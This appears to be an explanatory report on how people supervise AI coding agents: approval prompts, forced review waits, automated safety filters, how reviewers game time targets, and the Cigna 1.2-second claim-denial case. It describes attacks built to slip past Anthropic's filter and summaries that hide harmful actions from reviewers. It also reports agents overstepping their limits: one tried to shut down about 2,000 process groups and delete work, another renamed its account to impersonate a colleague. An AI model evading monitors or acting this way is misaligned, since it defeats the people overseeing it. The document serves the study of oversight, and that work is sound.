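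People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 when people resolved the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and failed on another rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they resolved. But someone who gave herself a 4 was not necessarily more thorough than someone who gave herself a 3. People also gave the rating after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had been thorough.

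The new display in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues seems to have made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard record. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had assessed as met, even if that assessment was wrong. People may have taken several ticks as independent confirmation, although the ticks only repeated the agent's own assessment. The size of the effect is very uncertain because people missed only 11 errors with each display.

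In Yan's experiment, people felt about equally in control whichever kind of permission system they used, even though those who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unrequested actions.

But better evidence can make confidence more accurate. Hossain and colleagues penalised people's confidence by how far it was from the truth, so someone who was 90 per cent sure and wrong got a much larger penalty than someone who was 60 per cent sure and wrong. The average penalty fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the fullest display. People also made fewer wrong decisions with that display, which alone would lower the penalty.

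### How developers supervise agents at work

Developers at work can choose what to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking after it had finished. Many also spent time beforehand writing instructions, agreeing on a plan and dividing the job into small pieces.

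They described several shortcuts for reviewing the finished code. Some judged the code by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others relied on automatic tests, skimmed a summary of the changes, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit".

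These shortcuts save time, and they work well when the plan and the tests are good. But they miss defects that pass the tests, which is the kind seeded in the coding experiment. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that he had assumed the code was correct because it had passed.

The interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so developers who now leave agents running for hours may supervise them differently.

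How much developers checked depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Both choices could be sensible, but a log of review times would make the second developer look careless. The log would also leave out time spent planning, so a developer who planned for an hour and read the code for five minutes would look less careful than one who skipped the planning and read for ten.

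## Should people who approve AI agents' actions be made to wait?

The best argument for a compulsory wait is that people approve some requests faster than anyone could read them. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for silent reading, a 60-word approval prompt takes 15 seconds. Someone who approves an unfamiliar one in two seconds hasn't read it, and locking the approve button would at least give her time to. The prompt may also be the last opportunity to stop a harmful action. As *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, an agent's actions may leave no trace in the code it produces. If the agent sent a password to an outside server while writing the code, a colleague who later reads all of it won't find out.

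No published experiment seems to have tested whether people refuse dangerous agent actions more often when they have to wait before approving them. Minimum inspection times in colonoscopy appeared to help most where doctors had been very fast, so a wait might also help people who click through approval prompts, who are even faster. But those doctors knew how to inspect a bowel, while someone who reads a shell command for 30 seconds may still not know what it does. A wait also doesn't ensure that they read the command at all.

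The other objection is that people can turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off approval prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, even though the program didn't make them wait. In Anthropic's tester study, people refused roughly 14 per cent of dangerous commands. Suppose a wait raised that share to 21 per cent but also drove a third of users to turn prompts off. The overall share would be back at 14 per cent. An employer could prevent that by locking the settings.

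Both objections are weaker if waits are rare. A 30-second lock on six actions a day adds up to three minutes, and few people would change their settings to avoid that. A short lock is probably worth having on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, if only to prevent accidental clicks, but it probably isn't worth having on every prompt.

### The sum for one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer gets 200 prompts a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes the condition for real review as

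V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L the time needed to review one properly and C the time the reviewer has. With a 30-second minimum, she needs 100 minutes a day. If she would otherwise have taken about 8 seconds per prompt, as people did in one of Yan's groups, the rule adds 73 minutes.

Suppose an automated filter allows the routine actions and sends her only six. If she spends ten minutes on each, she has time to open the file that the agent would run or look up what it did earlier. The six reviews take her an hour, which saves her 40 minutes.

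How much time the filter saves depends on how many false alarms it raises. If it flagged 20 actions instead of six, reviewing them at the same pace would take 200 minutes. The filter saves time only if it flags fewer than ten actions, or 5 per cent of the total.

The filter's misses matter more, because nobody reviews the actions it allows. If the filter misses a share m of dangerous actions, and the reviewer refuses a share d of those it sends her, together they stop (1 − m) × d of all dangerous actions. Suppose she refuses 90 per cent of the dangerous actions she sees when she takes ten minutes, and 60 per cent when a timer makes her wait 30 seconds. The 60 per cent is generous, since people who saw the exact action in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused only 57 per cent of unsafe requests, even though half of the requests were unsafe.

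| Dangerous actions the filter misses | Stopped by filter and reviewer | Stopped by a 30-second wait on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 84% | 60% |
| 11% | 80% | 60% |
| 17% | 75% | 60% |
| 33% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 45% | 60% |

On these assumptions, the filter is the better choice unless it misses more than a third of dangerous actions. Anthropic's filter missed 11 per cent of the commands in the tester study and 7 per cent of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, devised to get past it. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases. Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent figure doesn't show how often the filter misses harmful actions in ordinary use. A filter might miss far more at a company whose agents do unusual work.

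The company would also struggle to measure the filter's misses by checking at random. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the filter misses 11 per cent of those, it lets one through about every 45 working days. A reviewer who used her spare 40 minutes each day to inspect four of the allowed actions would find a missed one about once in nine years. To measure the misses, the company would have to plant dangerous actions and block them from running.

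Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when the filter is poor and the reviewer gets tired. In one version, the reviewer caught every dangerous action among her first 25 prompts, then her detection rate fell by two percentage points with each prompt until it reached 20 per cent. When the filter sent her all 125 actions in the test set, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting let 42 per cent through but still sent her 64 per cent of all the actions, so a company with a weak filter can't cut the number of prompts to a handful. Turan assumed how quickly people tire instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only that sending a reviewer more prompts could make a system less safe.

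Some experimental evidence supports sending people fewer cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which escalating selected cases improved detection by about 15 per cent compared with spreading attention across all cases, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. However, it describes its own design's benefit to reviewers' attention as "a design claim rather than a demonstrated result".

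With ten minutes, a reviewer can also see how an agent's actions connect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person asked to approve the message might have seen nothing wrong with it. To catch the error, she would have had to notice or remember the renaming.

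In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first error typically came 18 per cent of the way through, long before the failure became visible. An AI model annotated the runs, which came from research collections, so the exact figure may not apply to agents at work. But if errors usually start early, equal waits at every step make reviewers spend too much of their time on later steps.

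### What a very short review proves

A review too short for anyone to read the item shows that nobody read it. A long review doesn't show that anybody did. Suppose a reviewer reads half of her 200 prompts and approves the rest unread, some of them at once and others after leaving them open while she does something else:

| | Under 5 seconds | 5 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 99 |
| Not read | 40 | 60 |

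In 40 of the 41 short reviews (98 per cent), the reviewer didn't read the prompt. The same was true of 60 of the 159 long ones (38 per cent). A manager can therefore be almost sure that a reviewer who took a short time didn't read the prompt, but she can't assume that one who took a long time did.

If the manager locks the button for five seconds, all 200 reviews move into the right-hand column. Unless the lock changes what the reviewer does, 100 of them are still unread, but the manager can no longer identify the 40 that were obvious before. An enforced minimum therefore removes the most useful information in review times.

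A very short review time shows that nobody read the item, but the decision may still have been right. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so most unread approvals do no damage.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known case of suspiciously fast review concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who signed off denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

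The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so we don't know how long anyone spent on a particular claim. But 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to open a patient's file, and former employees said the doctors didn't see the files. We can't tell how many denials were wrong from the average, or from appeals, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed over a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency won after an outside doctor found that the test had been necessary.

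Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. When patients sued, Cigna's lawyers called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

The 1.2-second figure has been less prominent in court than in the press. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) repeats it in a summary of the patients' allegations. The judge dismissed some of the legal claims, partly because three of the patients had no evidence that PxDx had handled their insurance claims. But he let the patients proceed with a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, which is the duty to act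 in their interests.

That ruling depended on who had made the decision. Under the insurance plans, a medical director was to judge whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the program. The judge found that the plans' plain language didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". By this reasoning, Cigna would not have complied even if the doctor had waited a minute before pushing the button.

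A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't decide whether the allegations are true, according to Courthouse News. Both sides were still taking testimony in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the schedule put the trial in late 2027 at the earliest. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

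### Using time as a warning sign

A company can record review times without enforcing a minimum wait, and examine the reviews whose times are unusual. The simplest check is to compare each review time with the minimum time needed to read the item, based on its length and a fast reading speed. At 400 words a minute, that minimum is nine seconds for a 60-word prompt and about one second for a six-word command. A uniform 30-second wait would be far too long for that command and far too short for a 400-line change. The check would have to exempt requests the reviewer has already seen many times, since she can recognise them at a glance.

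A second check compares a reviewer with her own past. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work gets more complex. This avoids penalising someone who has always been fast because she is skilled. But a reviewer may also have become faster through practice, and someone who never read the prompts has no period of careful review to compare with.

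If it can, the company should count only the time reviewers spend attending to the prompt, for instance by leaving out periods when another window hides it. Even a record of where people look may not show how thoroughly they review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by AI but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

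A company can use rejection rates to check whether people are reviewing if it knows how often the agent is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is too strong when the reviewer has seen only a few wrong proposals. Suppose an audit finds that 2 per cent of an agent's proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of those. She has a 13 per cent chance of rejecting nothing in 200 proposals, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of rejecting nothing in 1,000. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and she still catches half the errors, she has a 61 per cent chance of rejecting nothing in 1,000, so a lack of rejections wouldn't show that she isn't reviewing.

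A fall in rejections is also easy to mistake for an improvement in the agent. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that an organisation sees only the errors its reviewers catch. If an agent makes 20 errors and the reviewers' detection rate drops from 80 to 30 per cent, the number of recorded errors falls from 16 to 6.

Seeded errors measure detection directly, but a few are not enough to rank individual reviewers reliably. If a manager intervenes whenever a reviewer misses at least five of ten seeded errors, she will wrongly single out 3 per cent of reviewers who normally catch 80 per cent of errors, and overlook 38 per cent of those who normally catch only half. It is safer to act on results pooled across a team or over several months.

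*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, combines several of these measures. Hsu is a former acting head of the American agency that supervises national banks. The proposal sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy. In T2, a person approves every important action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure.

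Under the proposal, a bank would need evidence that people's approvals were substantive before it could place an agent in T2. Switching on approval prompts wouldn't be enough. The evidence would include how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, whether the prompt shows what the action will affect, and the quality of their reviews in a sample. The bank would also seed wrong but harmless proposals and block them from running. If the records showed that people approved by reflex, the agent would count as T3, whatever its settings.

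This is a sensible way to use review times because no single number decides the outcome. Reclassifying the agent also puts the responsibility on the bank rather than the reviewer, since the bank may have given one person too many prompts. But banks would still have a reason to make their approval times look respectable.

### How reviewers would game a target

When people know their employer judges them partly by a measure, they change their behaviour to improve that measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the reviewer with 200 prompts has to average 30 seconds. She can approve 199 of them in two seconds each and leave the last one open for about 93 minutes while she has lunch. If her manager switches to the median, she only has to keep 101 prompts open for 30 seconds each and can approve the other 99 immediately.

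A reviewer can also change which prompts she gets. If she tells the agent to stop asking about routine commands, the remaining prompts will be harder, so her average review time will rise even though she checks no more carefully. Nobody will then be checking the routine commands.

A time target can even change reviewers' decisions. Cigna also timed its doctors on cases they examined individually. Its dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article reprinted by PNHP, an American doctors' group. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, quote one of these doctors, Debby Day, as saying, "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." They report that she kept finding errors in patients' files, such as the wrong name or body part. In one case, a nurse had listed a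 newborn's mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake and so avoided an almost certain denial, but her managers told her to work faster.

A minimum review time would reward slowness where Cigna's target rewarded speed, but people would still learn which decision meets the time requirement with the least effort. If an agent responds to every refusal with another prompt, and each prompt locks for 30 seconds, the reviewer can avoid the extra waits by approving.

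Reviewers are less likely to game their review times if those times don't affect pay or discipline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed seeded errors should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may later use the data to judge performance. A company that wants reviewers to be honest about how they work would have to rule out that use in advance.

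A system can also slow down the agents instead of the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system delays the agents' work, pauses the less important agents or brings in more reviewers. Reviewers then have time to read without being forced to wait before they approve an action.

### What the law requires

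Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but sets no minimum review time. A coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately. The requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

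Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone and gives people a right to human intervention in many of them. It doesn't specify how long the human must spend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that all such laws rely on, and warns that approving each action "degrades into rubber-stamping" when the volume is high.

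The California law that patients cite against Cigna requires whoever reviews a health insurance claim to be a licensed physician, or another licensed professional, who is competent to judge the clinical issues. A state regulation calls for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Neither sets a minimum time, but Dave Jones, California's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine a review of a few seconds meeting the standard. A lawyer could cite a 1.2-second review as evidence that an insurer broke such a rule, but a log of four-minute reviews would not be enough to show that an insurer had complied.

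### Prompts or automated checks?

Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. It thinks people can't review that many well, so it made automated checks the default. In the tester study, the automated filter blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. In one incident at Anthropic, the filter stopped an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete work in progress on hundreds of processors.

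Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use the automated checks submit about 25 per cent more code changes, although the keenest users may have been the first to adopt them.

Others agree that approving every action has become impractical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says this form of oversight is "already showing strain". It cites research predicting that attackers will wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A longer wait would not help a reviewer who sees only a misleading summary.

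Mitchell and colleagues warn that automation weakens human oversight. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. They add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents will learn to sound confident, and errors will become harder to spot. The evidence that automation weakens oversight comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from people's accounts of their own experience, so we don't know how fast this happens to people who supervise agents.

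The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues blame constant prompts for "approval fatigue", and their remedies include automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes changes. Both positions are compatible with the layered design in Huang and Zhou's *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), in which software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and leaves the rest to a person.

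They differ more over what the reviewer needs to stay competent. A reviewer who sees only six of 200 actions gets little sense of what the agent normally does, like a radiologist who no longer reads normal scans. Mitchell and colleagues would have her regularly do the underlying work without AI, and she could use the 40 minutes a day that the filter saves to do it.
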